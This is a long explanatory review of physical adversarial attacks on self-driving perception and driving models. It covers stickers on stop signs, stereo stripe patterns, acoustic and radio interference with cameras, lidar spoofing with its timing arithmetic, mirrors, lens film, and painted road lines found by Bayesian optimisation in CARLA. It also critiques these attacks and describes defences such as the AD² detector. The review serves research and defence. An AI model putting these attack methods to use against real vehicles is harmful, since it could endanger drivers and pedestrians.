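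A classifier for 17 kinds of American road sign classified the stickered stop sign as "speed limit 45" in laboratory photographs from all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested, between 1.5 and 12 metres and up to 60 degrees. In some cases the margin was small. At 1.5 metres and 45 degrees, the classifier's confidence was 37% for the speed limit and 31% for "stop". A second sticker design, which imitated the graffiti words "LOVE" and "HATE", succeeded in two thirds of the cases.

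In the drive-by test, a camera filmed from a car that started about 76 metres away and approached at up to 32 km/h. Given every tenth frame, the classifier read the wrong speed limit in 84.8% of them. Stickers designed for a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, succeeded in 80% of the laboratory cases and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of every image by hand before classification. With more random crops, the stickers produced the target label on the first classifier in about 70% of cases, and some wrong label in 90%. A car has to work without manual cropping, and researchers next disputed how much this difference mattered.

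### From a classifier to a detector

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the sticker study. Both detected the altered signs about as well as normal ones. Lu and colleagues argued that fooling a road-sign classifier poses no threat by itself, because a car first has to find the sign in a larger scene.

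Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why an attack is harder when the system must find the sign as well as label it. A classifier is given tightly cropped and resized images, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are inaccurate and shift around the sign, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage in a slightly different place each time. A detector also bases each decision on more pixels than the sticker study's classifiers, which worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and some detectors use the sign's surroundings. They concluded that there was not yet any evidence of a physical pattern that fools a detector.

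This was accurate in October 2017, but the test was a transfer attack because Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for other models. By December, the sceptics' group had published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), and two fuller replies followed in 2018.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels each region. They used expectation over transformation and lowered the average loss over all the proposed regions. They changed only the red part of the stop sign, so that people could still read the white letters. They put each printed sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards both from about 61 metres away, at 8 to 24 km/h. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It labelled the sign designed to be detected as a person as "person" in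 190 of 405 frames and as a stop sign in 1. It did not recognise the other two designs as stop signs in any of their 445 and 367 frames, so a majority vote across frames would still have missed all three printed signs.

The second reply, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), came from the sticker team, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. They minimised the highest stop-sign probability that YOLO v2 gave to any box in the picture. They also moved and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation, because their first patterns had failed as soon as the sign changed position. They tested a pair of rectangular stickers and a poster that covered the whole sign. The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

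| Attack and detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 (known to the attacker) | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster, Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These results answer both of Lu and colleagues' objections when the attacker knows the detector, but much of their scepticism was justified for unknown detectors. The stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in fewer than one in five outdoor frames. Chen and colleagues had even less success with transfer, as six of the seven other detectors they tested found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of the untargeted design.

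### Signs that appear from nothing

All these detector experiments are hiding attacks. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) tests both hiding and appearing attacks on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, with stop signs, people and traffic lights among the objects made to appear. The sticker team also tried an appearing attack, putting several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall. YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The team had spent less time on this attack and filmed from within three metres.

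In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) modified harmless signs to fool a traffic sign recognition system. The system detects circles in the picture and passes each one to a classifier that distinguishes 43 German traffic signs. It also detects round company logos, but the classifier normally gives them low confidence and a label that changes from frame to frame, so the system can discard them. The attack makes the confidence high and the label stable. In one example, the classifier labelled a logo "bicycles crossing" with 59% confidence before the change and "stop" with a confidence that rounds to 100% after it.

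They optimised over random changes in perspective, brightness and image size, and set a minimum strength for the perturbation because very small changes disappear in printing and filming. One disguise was a slightly altered logo, and the other was a blank disc on which the optimisation coloured in a chosen text such as "Hello, World".

For the drive-by test, the researchers stuck posters 76 centimetres wide on a pole and approached from about 24 metres at 16 km/h. The classifier read the sign the attackers intended in 95.24% of frames for the custom signs but only 56.60% for the logos. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 95% for physical tests, which doesn't hold for the logos, the better disguise. The percentages also exclude every frame in which the system failed to find the circle. The sample was small, at about 33 frames per run, because the approach took about five and a half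 seconds and the researchers used every fifth frame from a camera that records 30 a second.

### What a share of frames leaves out

As the example of the ten car models showed, where the missed frames fall matters more than how many there are. At 50 km/h, a car braking comfortably at 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop. Eykholt and colleagues began filming for their detector test about 9 metres from the sign. Their 63.5% therefore covers only distances at which such a car should already have been braking, and not the greater distances at which it has to decide whether to brake.

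The same figure may understate the attack's effectiveness in another way. The researchers noticed that YOLO often detected the sign again when the camera was almost level with it and the stickers began to leave the picture. Those frames count as failures of the attack, although a detection at that point is too late to be useful.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 230 frames from a few seconds of film are much weaker evidence than 230 separate encounters. Most of these experiments used one or two printed signs and slow approaches, and none connected the model to the brakes. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that they had attacked the detector in isolation and that the effect on a full control system was an open question. Other researchers have since tested such attacks in complete driving systems and on production cars, in many cases with much lower success rates.

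### Why not knock the sign over?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works against every model, and is unaffected by light, distance or angle, so the objection holds however high the success rates of adversarial signs become. Wind also blows signs over, so the designers of self-driving cars have to make the cars safe at junctions where the sign is missing.

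The objection is right for an attacker who wants to cause a crash at a junction and doesn't care which car is involved. Stickers require a model to optimise against, careful manufacture and some luck, and they work less reliably than a bag over the sign. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) lowers the effort somewhat by using plain black or white stickers that go in the same place on every sign, so the attacker doesn't need a new design for each, but a bag is still simpler.

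Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may give the attacker deniability and more time before someone discovers it. Drivers can see that a sign has a bag over it, and somebody will probably report it. They can still read a sign with stickers on it, so a road crew may leave the stickers there for months. But there is little evidence that such disguises work. Eykholt and colleagues compared their stickers to ordinary graffiti without reporting any test of what passers-by thought. Chen and colleagues expected people to notice their altered signs, though not to misread them.

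The other possible gain is selectivity, because a perturbation affects only vehicles whose model misreads it, whereas a missing sign endangers every driver. The poor transfer between detectors, usually a weakness, would suit an attacker who wanted to discredit one manufacturer or extort money from it. That attacker would need good access to the manufacturer's model, which again limits who could carry out the attack.

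The argument about missing signs is stronger than the one about simple vandalism. If a car uses a map or watches the crossing traffic well enough to cope with a fallen sign, it should also cope with a hidden one. The same precautions help less against attacks that make a sign appear, since a car that ignored every unexpected stop sign would ignore real temporary ones. However, an attacker could also put up a real stop sign, and the altered logo's only advantage over this is that people don't see a stop sign in it.

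Gilmer and colleagues' objection therefore defeats the usual stop-sign scenario but not a narrower one, a hidden attack on particular vehicles. The objection is also weaker when an attacker cannot simply remove the target, as with the car's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead.

### Stripes that change the distance

Many robots and some vehicles measure distance with a stereo camera, two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures its disparity, the number of pixels by which its position differs. The distance is

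Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 20 centimetres, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels.

A repeating pattern makes it ambiguous which points in a pair of stereo images match. If stripes on an object 10 metres away repeat every 10 centimetres, they repeat every 10 pixels in the image. A stripe in the left image then matches the same stripe in the right image at a shift of 20 pixels, but it also matches the neighbouring stripes at shifts of 10 and 30 pixels. These wrong matches correspond to distances of 20 and 6.7 metres. An attacker doesn't need the model's weights to design such a pattern, because the ambiguity is in the scene.

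In September 2026, the University of Florida announced the results of a study led by Sara Rampazzi, with two Japanese universities, in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement doesn't give a success rate or the size of the error in metres.

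In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that repeating an optimised texture misled stereo models in digital tests but worked poorly as a physical patch. Adding regular gaps between the repeats, which produces stripes, made the patch much stronger, and the optimised version also fooled a commercial Intel RealSense depth camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that patches work better when the attacker doesn't tune individual pixels. In difficult conditions such as low light, its patch can raise the error score above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while attacks that tune pixels stay close to 0. As in Kurakin and colleagues' printouts, coarse structure survives better than fine detail.

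Underestimating the distance to an object causes needless braking, which endangers the vehicles behind, while overestimating it could cause a collision with the object. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) try to cause a form of overestimation by designing a texture for a whole vehicle that makes it merge with the background in the depth map. They report that stereo models then produce wrong distances.

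Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same confusion without an attacker, which is why Rampazzi calls it a safety problem. Gilmer and colleagues' question about the attacker's easier options doesn't apply then. The defence developed by Rampazzi's team doesn't depend on recognising an attack. For conventional algorithms, the team added a software check that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from settling on a wrong match. For AI models, it changed the models instead of training them on more striped pictures. The team tested these changes in simulation and with a real vehicle at the university's test facility.

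## Attacks that disturb the camera or lidar instead of the scene

A camera should respond only to light, but sound can shake its parts and radio waves can induce voltages in its wiring. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) traces such weaknesses to imperfections in a sensor's materials, mechanics and electronics. Some attackers exploit these weaknesses to corrupt the image, while others send false laser light to a lidar or stick something over the sensor. Most of these attacks work without knowledge of the driving model, but they require special equipment, good timing or close access to the car.

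### Sound that blurs the picture

Many cameras contain an image stabiliser. A gyroscope, a tiny vibrating mass on a chip, measures how the camera rotates, and a motor shifts the lens or image sensor the other way to keep the picture steady. Sound at the gyroscope's resonant frequency shakes the mass, so the gyroscope registers a rotation even if the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for this false rotation, which blurs the picture. According to *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), stabilisers are especially sensitive to ultrasound, which people nearby wouldn't hear.

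The length of the smear in pixels is roughly the focal length in pixels times the false rotation rate times the exposure time. A focal length of 1,000 pixels, a false rotation rate of 1 radian per second and an exposure of 10 milliseconds give a smear of 10 pixels, which is as wide as a pedestrian half a metre across would appear from 50 metres away. In bright daylight, an exposure of 1 millisecond would cut the smear to 1 pixel, so the attack should work better at night.

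In 2021, Ji, Cheng and colleagues introduced Poltergeist, an attack that uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the image. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes how their attacker optimises the sound to cause errors in a vision model while keeping the sound unnoticed. An attacker who only wants blur can skip the optimisation, but still needs a suitable loudspeaker and the camera's resonant frequency, which they could measure on another camera of the same type. The sound also has to keep reaching the camera while the car moves. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) extends the attack to cameras without a stabiliser, using low-frequency sound to shake the camera's structure directly.

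### Radio waves that colour it

An image sensor sends its picture to the processor row by row as a fast electrical signal, and the wires between them can act as an antenna. A strong electromagnetic signal at the right frequency corrupts the data. The errors look like coloured strips because most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, with red and green pixels in one row and green and blue in the next. If the processor loses a row, it assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow, until losing another row corrects the order.

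The attacker needs a signal generator, an amplifier and an antenna, and must find a frequency that the wiring picks up. The antenna must be fairly near the car because the signal weakens with distance. An attacker outside the car has little control over what the strips cover, because placing one over a particular pedestrian would require knowing when the camera sends each row.

Shining a light into the lens is simpler, but an LED can blind a camera only in the dark and from within a few metres, according to *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). The paper describes lasers as more realistic.

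### Lidar returns that come from the attacker

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and measures the time t until the echo returns. The distance is c·t/2, where c is the speed of light, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. The lidar cannot easily distinguish its own echo from a pulse from someone else's laser.

Suppose the attacker stands 30 metres from the lidar. If the attacker waits to detect the lidar's pulse before firing back, the attacker's pulse arrives at least 200 nanoseconds after the lidar fired, and the false point appears at 30 metres or further. To place a point at 20 metres, the attacker's pulse has to arrive after 133 nanoseconds. The attacker must therefore predict the lidar's next pulse and fire 67 nanoseconds before it reaches the attacker. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres.

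*An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023) summarises the early experiments. Petit and colleagues attacked a camera and a lidar with cheap parts such as laser pointers and LEDs. Shin and colleagues then made false points appear closer than the device that produced them. Cao and colleagues had a 75% success rate against the lidar perception of Baidu Apollo, a driving system.

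A car with both a camera and a lidar can compare their data. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) shows that this comparison filters out simple fakes, because no object appears in the camera image where the lidar reports one. But a single camera image gives direction much more reliably than distance, so false points in front of or behind a real car, along the same line of sight, still match the image. According to Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022), a few such points can shift the perceived position of a nearby car by several metres. Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers, said this could make adaptive cruise control respond as if the car ahead were slowing down or speeding up. The attacker doesn't need to know the model, but has to aim a precisely timed laser at a moving sensor.

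Mirrors can also produce false returns, without electronics or timing. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2026) show that a flat mirror can create a phantom obstacle by sending the beam along an indirect path, or hide a real one by deflecting the beam away from it. A mirror of 0.18 square metres, costing under $60, was enough to produce confident false detections of a vehicle. In tests on a full driving system, the phantoms triggered emergency braking. Placing a mirror by the road is a physical attack because it changes the scene, and it is much cheaper than using a laser to fool a lidar.

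### Tape over the sensor

An attacker who can touch a parked car can tamper with its camera instead of altering objects in traffic. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) places a sticker with a designed pattern of dots on a camera lens. The dots appear in the image only as faint, blurry spots, but they made a classifier label a keyboard "computer mouse" from most angles. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses a small scratch on the lens instead. The attacker needs access to the car only once because the scratch travels with it, whereas a sticker on a stop sign affects only one junction.

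In August 2026, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. They shifted the field of view of cameras and lidars by covering them with direction turning film, a tape that bends light by a fixed angle. They tested the attack in simulation, in the laboratory and on a real autonomous research vehicle. A 20-degree shift significantly disrupted camera-based lane detection and lidar odometry, which estimates the car's own movement by comparing successive scans. The team warns that this could cause a car to cross into the opposite lane.

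The film had only a minor effect on the confidence of object detectors, which makes sense because a car seen through it still looks like a car, only in the wrong place. At 20 degrees, a vehicle 20 metres straight ahead appears almost 7 metres to the side, or about two lanes away. A safety check that looks for low confidence would miss this displacement. Calipari and colleagues propose looking for optical traces of the film and contradictions in the scene instead.

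Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that putting film on a camera or lidar requires physical contact, but no knowledge of the model and no timing. He adds that both kinds of sensor can be reached from outside the car and that few owners check them for tape. Checking the sensors at the start of each drive could be an easy defence, since the film is already there before the car moves.

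### A simulated drive with disturbed cameras

None of this shows how a complete end-to-end driving model would react. Sahu and colleagues tested that in CARLA, the simulator Boloor and colleagues also used for their painted roads. The car drove a 1,130-metre route through a town with heavy traffic. Twenty times a second, the simulator waited for the driving model's command before moving the car.

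They used two publicly released models, Transfuser and Interfuser, which both combine camera and lidar data. Transfuser predicts a series of points for the car to follow, and a controller turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands. Interfuser also predicts where other objects are and which traffic rules apply, and passes its output through a safety controller that can restrain the car.

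The attacker had no access to the models. The experimenters imitated the Poltergeist attack by blurring the camera images and imitated electromagnetic interference by adding coloured strips at three levels of severity. The third attack, which was digital, added faint "ghost objects" prepared in advance from other data, changing each pixel value by at most 4 or 8 brightness steps. The experimenters applied each attack to every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (just under twice a second). The lidar and the other sensors worked normally.

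With all its penalty factors written out, CARLA's driving score is:

driving score = R × 0.5ᵃ × 0.6ᵇ × 0.65ᶜ × 0.7ᵈ × 0.8ᵉ

R is the percentage of the route completed. The exponents count collisions with pedestrians (a), vehicles (b) and fixed objects (c), and the red lights (d) and stop signs (e) that the car ran. With blur on every eleventh frame, Transfuser finished the route with two collisions and scored 36. That score fits two collisions with vehicles, since 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36, and no other pair gives the same result.

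Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.24. The table shows their scores under attack.

| Attack | Transfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 | 1.47 | 26.13 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, budget 4 | 23.4 | 1.13 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, budget 8 | 5.44 | 21.6 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
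| Strips, low severity | 12.96 | 12.96 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Strips, medium | 69.89 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Strips, high | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur did the most consistent damage, and both cars ended up stuck. Transfuser completed 65% of the route, with eleven collisions, and ran three red lights. Interfuser completed only 9%, had two collisions and ran a red light, and almost half of its driving was outside its lanes.

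This contrasts with *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), which found that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on cars with several sensors. Those systems relied heavily on the lidar to locate objects. Transfuser and Interfuser also had a working lidar, but it didn't protect them. They may have learned to combine the sensors from data in which the cameras worked, and so never learned to rely on the lidar when the images were bad.

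Very low scores can also result from quite different outcomes. Transfuser scored 0.13 under continuous blur, with eleven collisions, and 0.26 under severe strips, where the car stopped after about three metres and hit nothing. Stopping like this is a nuisance, and possibly a danger to traffic behind, but it is less serious than the collisions.

### What one route can support

Other results in the table are hard to explain as effects of the attacks. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its runs with coloured strips, well above its score in the clean run. It finished the route in 16 of its 18 attacked runs, but not in the clean run. Sahu and colleagues explain that the clean run timed out because Interfuser drove slowly and made unnecessary stops. The strips may have suppressed some of those stops, or the traffic may have been easier to drive in.

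Stronger attacks didn't reliably do more damage either. Ghost objects on every fourth frame reduced Transfuser's score to 1.13 with the smaller budget but only to 21.6 with the larger one. The larger budget made this attack more effective in only three of the six comparisons, made no difference in two and made it less effective in one, although Sahu and colleagues write that the attack becomes more effective as the budget grows. For the strips, they suggest that the outcome depends on whether the colour happens to cover something important.

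Chance is at least as good an explanation. The paper acknowledges that the simulator is partly random and that a slightly different command can change how the surrounding traffic behaves. A single collision with a vehicle lowers a perfect score to 60. The paper reports only one run for each setting, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary without an attack.

One clean run is too few to confirm the paper's claim that disturbing the camera about twice a second is enough to destabilise driving. Transfuser had at least one collision in each of the six runs with an attack on every eleventh frame, and none in its clean run. If it normally had a collision on half of its drives, the chance of one in all six runs would be 1 in 64. If it normally had one on four drives out of five, the chance would be about 1 in 4. Repeated clean runs would show how often it has collisions without an attack.

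The collapse under continuous blur is much less likely to be due to chance, because it was very large, it affected both models, and both scores recovered as the blur became less frequent. The study is good evidence that these two models cannot cope with heavy, lasting blur on that road, but it doesn't give a failure rate for other roads or reliably rank the weaker attacks. It also doesn't show that anyone could produce such blur with sound, because the experimenters applied it directly to the images. A real attacker would have to disturb the cameras for the whole drive.

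### A detector with a perfect score

Sahu and colleagues also built AD², a detector that checks the camera pictures without access to the driving model. It takes pictures from three cameras at two successive moments. Where neighbouring cameras' views overlap, they should agree, and each view should change smoothly over time. A small neural network learns to recognise when either condition fails, and labels the current pictures as clean or as one of the three attacks. This takes 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics card.

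After training on one route, AD² correctly labelled all 4,450 samples from another. The best competing detector, which is about twenty times larger, reached 98.1%. But AD² was trained on examples of all three attacks. A method that looks for unusual images without learning the attacks first separated some of the blurred images from the clean ones but largely failed on the strips and ghost objects. An unfamiliar kind of interference could therefore get past a detector like AD².

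A perfect score on a test of this size also does not rule out false alarms. The test had 1,780 clean samples, and zero errors among them is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 600. At twenty checks a second, that would be two false alarms a minute, too many for a car that pulls over at each one.

Sahu and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise makes difficult. This argument is plausible for blur and strips, but not for the ghost objects, because a digital attacker controls every pixel and could optimise against the detector and the driving model together. Sahu and colleagues also leave the car's response to an alarm for future work, and suggest a backup controller that parks the car safely. An attacker could then stop the car by setting off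 the alarm on purpose.

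## Painted lines against end-to-end driving models in simulation

An attacker can paint lines on a road without a laser, a loudspeaker or contact with the car. Boloor and colleagues tested how much harm one or two black lines can do when an end-to-end model is driving. Theirs is the founding study of attacks on end-to-end driving models, and later researchers have compared their road-surface attacks with it.

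### Two models and a square of road

The targets were the two end-to-end models that came with version 0.8.2 of the CARLA simulator. Both rely on a forward camera and control the steering, throttle and brakes. The imitation-learning model learned to copy human driving in the simulator. It also receives the car's speed and a route command, which tells it to follow the lane or to turn left, turn right or go straight at a junction. The command selects one of the network's branches, each of which handles a different part of the driving task. The reinforcement-learning model learned from rewards, without human examples. It drove worse in unfamiliar surroundings, so the imitation-learning model became the main target.

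Boloor and colleagues modified the simulator to lay a transparent square, as wide as the road, over a chosen stretch, and a program drew black lines on it. A single line has two adjustable values, its position and its angle. A pair of parallel lines adds a third, the gap between them, and two independent lines have four. The lines' width, length and colour stayed fixed. Each run lasted six to ten seconds (60 to 100 frames at ten frames a second), on roads where the models committed few or no violations without the paint.

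This is a black-box attack in which each query is a whole simulated drive. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, but does need a copy of the model to run in a simulator, a simulated version of the target road, and the steering angle for every frame.

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), the first version of the study, Boloor, He and colleagues tried patterns on an evenly spaced grid. Pairs of lines caused more serious violations than single lines, and the reinforcement-learning model did worse than the imitation-learning model. Some patterns caused violations by both models, so the weakness was not limited to one training method.

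### What the search should maximise

Violations are a yes-or-no outcome, so a search that used only violations would get no information from near misses. Boloor and colleagues therefore compared three substitute objectives. In the formulas below, θᵢ and pᵢ are the steering angle and the car's position in frame i with the paint on the road, and θᵢ⁰ and pᵢ⁰ are the same values from a run without the paint. The sums cover the frames in which the painted stretch is in view.

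- Sum of steering angles: maximise Σ θᵢ to push the car right, or minimise it to push the car left.
- Absolute steering difference: maximise Σ |θᵢ − θᵢ⁰|.
- Path deviation: maximise √(Σ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ⁰‖²).

The sum of steering angles can hide a swerve if the car recovers. Suppose the lines on a straight road make the model steer left at −0.3 for five frames, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the model then corrects with +0.3 for five frames. The sum is zero, as it would be for a car that never swerved, even though this car has moved sideways and may now be in the opposite lane. The absolute differences from straight-ahead steering add up to 3.0, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The imitation-learning model was good at such corrections because its developers had randomly shifted the car's starting position during training.

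The sum of the steering angles also failed on left-hand bends, for another reason. One successful pattern there changed the throttle as well as the steering. The car sped up and got further along the road, but the sum was almost the same as in the clean run.

Path deviation did better than the sum on straight roads and right-hand bends but worse on left-hand bends. Because it compares positions at the same moment, a car that stays perfectly in its lane but drives more slowly than before also scores a large deviation. The absolute steering difference worked best overall, but it doesn't let the attacker control the direction in which the car leaves its lane.

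### Choosing the next line to paint

A grid search with the same spacing between values takes about 375 runs for a single line, 1,440 for a parallel pair and 12,960 for two independent lines. Boloor and colleagues say the last search takes about 45 days for one driving scenario. At their figure of 20 to 40 seconds per run, it would take only three to six days, which is still long for a single stretch of road.

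They turned to Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function when each evaluation is expensive and no gradient is available:

1. Paint 400 random patterns, one after another, and record the objective for each run.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts a score μ for any untested pattern, with an uncertainty σ.
3. For untested patterns, calculate the expected improvement over the best score so far.
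4. Paint the pattern with the highest expected improvement and run the simulator.
5. Add the result to the data, update the Gaussian process and return to step 3, for 600 further runs.

The Gaussian process rests on the assumption that similar patterns get similar scores. For two patterns whose parameters lie a distance r apart, the assumed similarity is

k = (1 + √5·r/ℓ + 5r²/(3ℓ²)) · exp(−√5·r/ℓ)

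where ℓ is a length scale that the method fits to the data. Identical patterns have a similarity of 1. At a distance of ℓ it is 0.52, and at three times ℓ it is only 0.03, so a test says almost nothing about patterns that far away.

The expected improvement is

u = (μ − y)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), with z = (μ − y)/σ

where y is the best score so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Say the best score is 10. A pattern close to the current best has a predicted score of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.5, which gives an expected improvement of 0.20. A pattern in an unexplored region has a predicted score of only 8 but an uncertainty of 4, which gives 0.79. The method tries the second pattern, because it has a better chance of beating 10 by a wide margin. As the uncertainty shrinks, the search concentrates on small variations of patterns that have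 already worked.

A thousand runs of 20 to 40 seconds take about 6 to 11 hours, so an attacker with one good graphics card could design a pattern for one stretch of road overnight, if the simulated road and model match the real ones. Boloor and colleagues could run 16 copies of the simulator at once on eight graphics cards, which speeds up the random phase and lets them search several roads in parallel. In the guided phase, runs for the same road must be done in sequence because each depends on the result of the previous one.

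### Right turns, left turns and straight roads

The table gives the share of the 600 guided runs in which the imitation-learning model's car entered the opposite lane or had a collision. The categories overlap because a car can cross the opposite lane before colliding.

| Objective | Right turn: opposite lane | Right turn: collision | Straight: opposite lane | Straight: collision | Left turn: opposite lane | Left turn: collision |
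|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 24.5% | 9.5% | 1% | 0% | 81.8% | 0% |
| Path deviation | 40.2% | 24.0% | 76.2% | 2.5% | 35.4% | 0% |
| Absolute steering difference | 100% | 95.2% | 77.3% | 7.5% | 99.8% | 0% |

With the best objective, the car crashed in 95.2% of the runs on the right-hand bend, 7.5% of those on the straight road and none on the left-hand bend. Boloor and colleagues had expected straight roads to be relatively safe, but the weakness on right turns surprised them. On left-hand bends the cars never left the road, but nearly all of them entered the opposite lane, where a crash would depend on oncoming traffic. In right-hand traffic that lane is on the inside of a left-hand bend, so the cars must have cut the corner.

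These percentages do not measure the chance that a black line will cause a crash, because the optimiser chose all 600 patterns and kept trying ones similar to those that had worked. The 571 collisions on the right-hand bend may therefore come from variations on a few designs. The grid search in the first version gives a better idea of how common dangerous lines are. Of the 375 parallel pairs, the strongest were among the roughly 80 with angles between 90 and 115 degrees.

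An attacker needs only one pattern, so it would be more useful to know how often the best one causes a crash on repeated drives, at different speeds and in different light. A high share of successful guided runs shows that the search is efficient and that small errors in painting the lines would probably not ruin the attack.

### Sending the car down another road

Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take a different route without any violation, which they call hijacking. At a three-way junction, they first gave the model the attacker's preferred command, such as "turn right", and recorded its steering angles θᵢ*. They then restored the correct command and searched for lines that make the steering follow the recording:

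minimise Σ |θᵢ − θᵢ*|

A run counted as a success only if the car took the attacker's turn and committed no violation on the way.

| Correct route | Attacker's route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 25.9% |
| Left | Straight | 23.7% |
| Straight | Right | 14.8% |
| Left | Right | 14.3% |
| Right | Left | 1.4% |
| Straight | Left | 0% |

The attack worked for five of the six combinations, although it rarely sent the car left. Even the low success rates are notable because the model still received the correct route command and used the branch for that manoeuvre. To send a right-turning car left, the lines must make the right-turn branch steer left accurately enough for the car to finish the turn in its lane. Patterns that merely caused a violation were possible on every route.

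This attack requires the attacker to know the full sequence of steering angles in advance. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, removed this requirement by letting the attacker choose only where the car should end up. They trained a second network to predict the next picture from the current picture and the driver's action. This network replaced the simulator, which let them calculate how each pixel of a pattern on the ground would affect the car's position up to 25 time steps later.

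The pattern brought a reinforcement-learning driver to the chosen place in all three scenarios, though not at exactly the chosen angle. Random patterns hardly changed its path. But the attackers knew the driver's weights, and they tested the attack in CarRacing, a simple driving game with a view from above. The pattern stayed at least partly in view throughout, and the attack weakened when part of it moved out of sight. On a real road, a marking appears at a shallow angle to a car's forward camera and leaves its view as the car drives over it, which makes the attack considerably harder.

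### Lines that resemble a kerb

To find out why the lines work, Boloor and colleagues examined the imitation-learning network on a right-hand bend. They took the 200 strongest activations in the fifth of its eight convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and used a method called deconvolution to trace them back to the pixels that produced them. This shows what the network is responding to.

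Without the paint, the network responded most strongly along the curve of the double yellow line and steered right at +0.58. With two black lines painted on the road, it responded mainly to those lines and steered left at −0.18. On an ordinary left-hand bend, it responded mainly to the kerb and steered left at −0.24. Because the last two response patterns look alike, Boloor and colleagues concluded that the network treats the painted lines as a kerb and steers away from them.

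The change from +0.58 to −0.18 is direct evidence that the lines reverse the steering. The kerb explanation is plausible but less certain, because it rests on a resemblance between two reconstructed frames, one from each case. A stronger test would vary how closely the lines resemble a kerb and check whether the steering changes accordingly.

The painted lines may fool the driving model because they look like something that matters on a road. If so, these attacks differ from the faint pixel patterns that fool image classifiers, and, as Boloor and colleagues suggest, more varied training images could teach the model to ignore the lines.

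The lines do not meet Boloor and colleagues' requirement that an attack be unsuspicious. They call the successful patterns "conspicuous", and a road crew might well remove two thick black bars at a bend. The results are also limited to two early single-camera models in one version of one simulator.

### A faster search against the same model

Some of the same researchers later replaced most of the simulated drives with image editing. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) recorded a few drives on the clean road and measured how a mark on the road would appear in every frame. They could then insert coloured rectangles into the recordings and use gradients through the driving network to compute how to change each rectangle's shape and colour, which makes this a white-box attack.

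Inserting the rectangles into a single recording would not account for the car's steering corrections, so Yang and colleagues also recorded drives with small random steering errors to the left and to the right. The pattern then had to work after the car had begun to drift. Their scoring system gives 2 penalty points for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle or a fixed object, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. With five rectangles, adding these two drives to the original raised the average penalty from 4.17 to 6.65 points.

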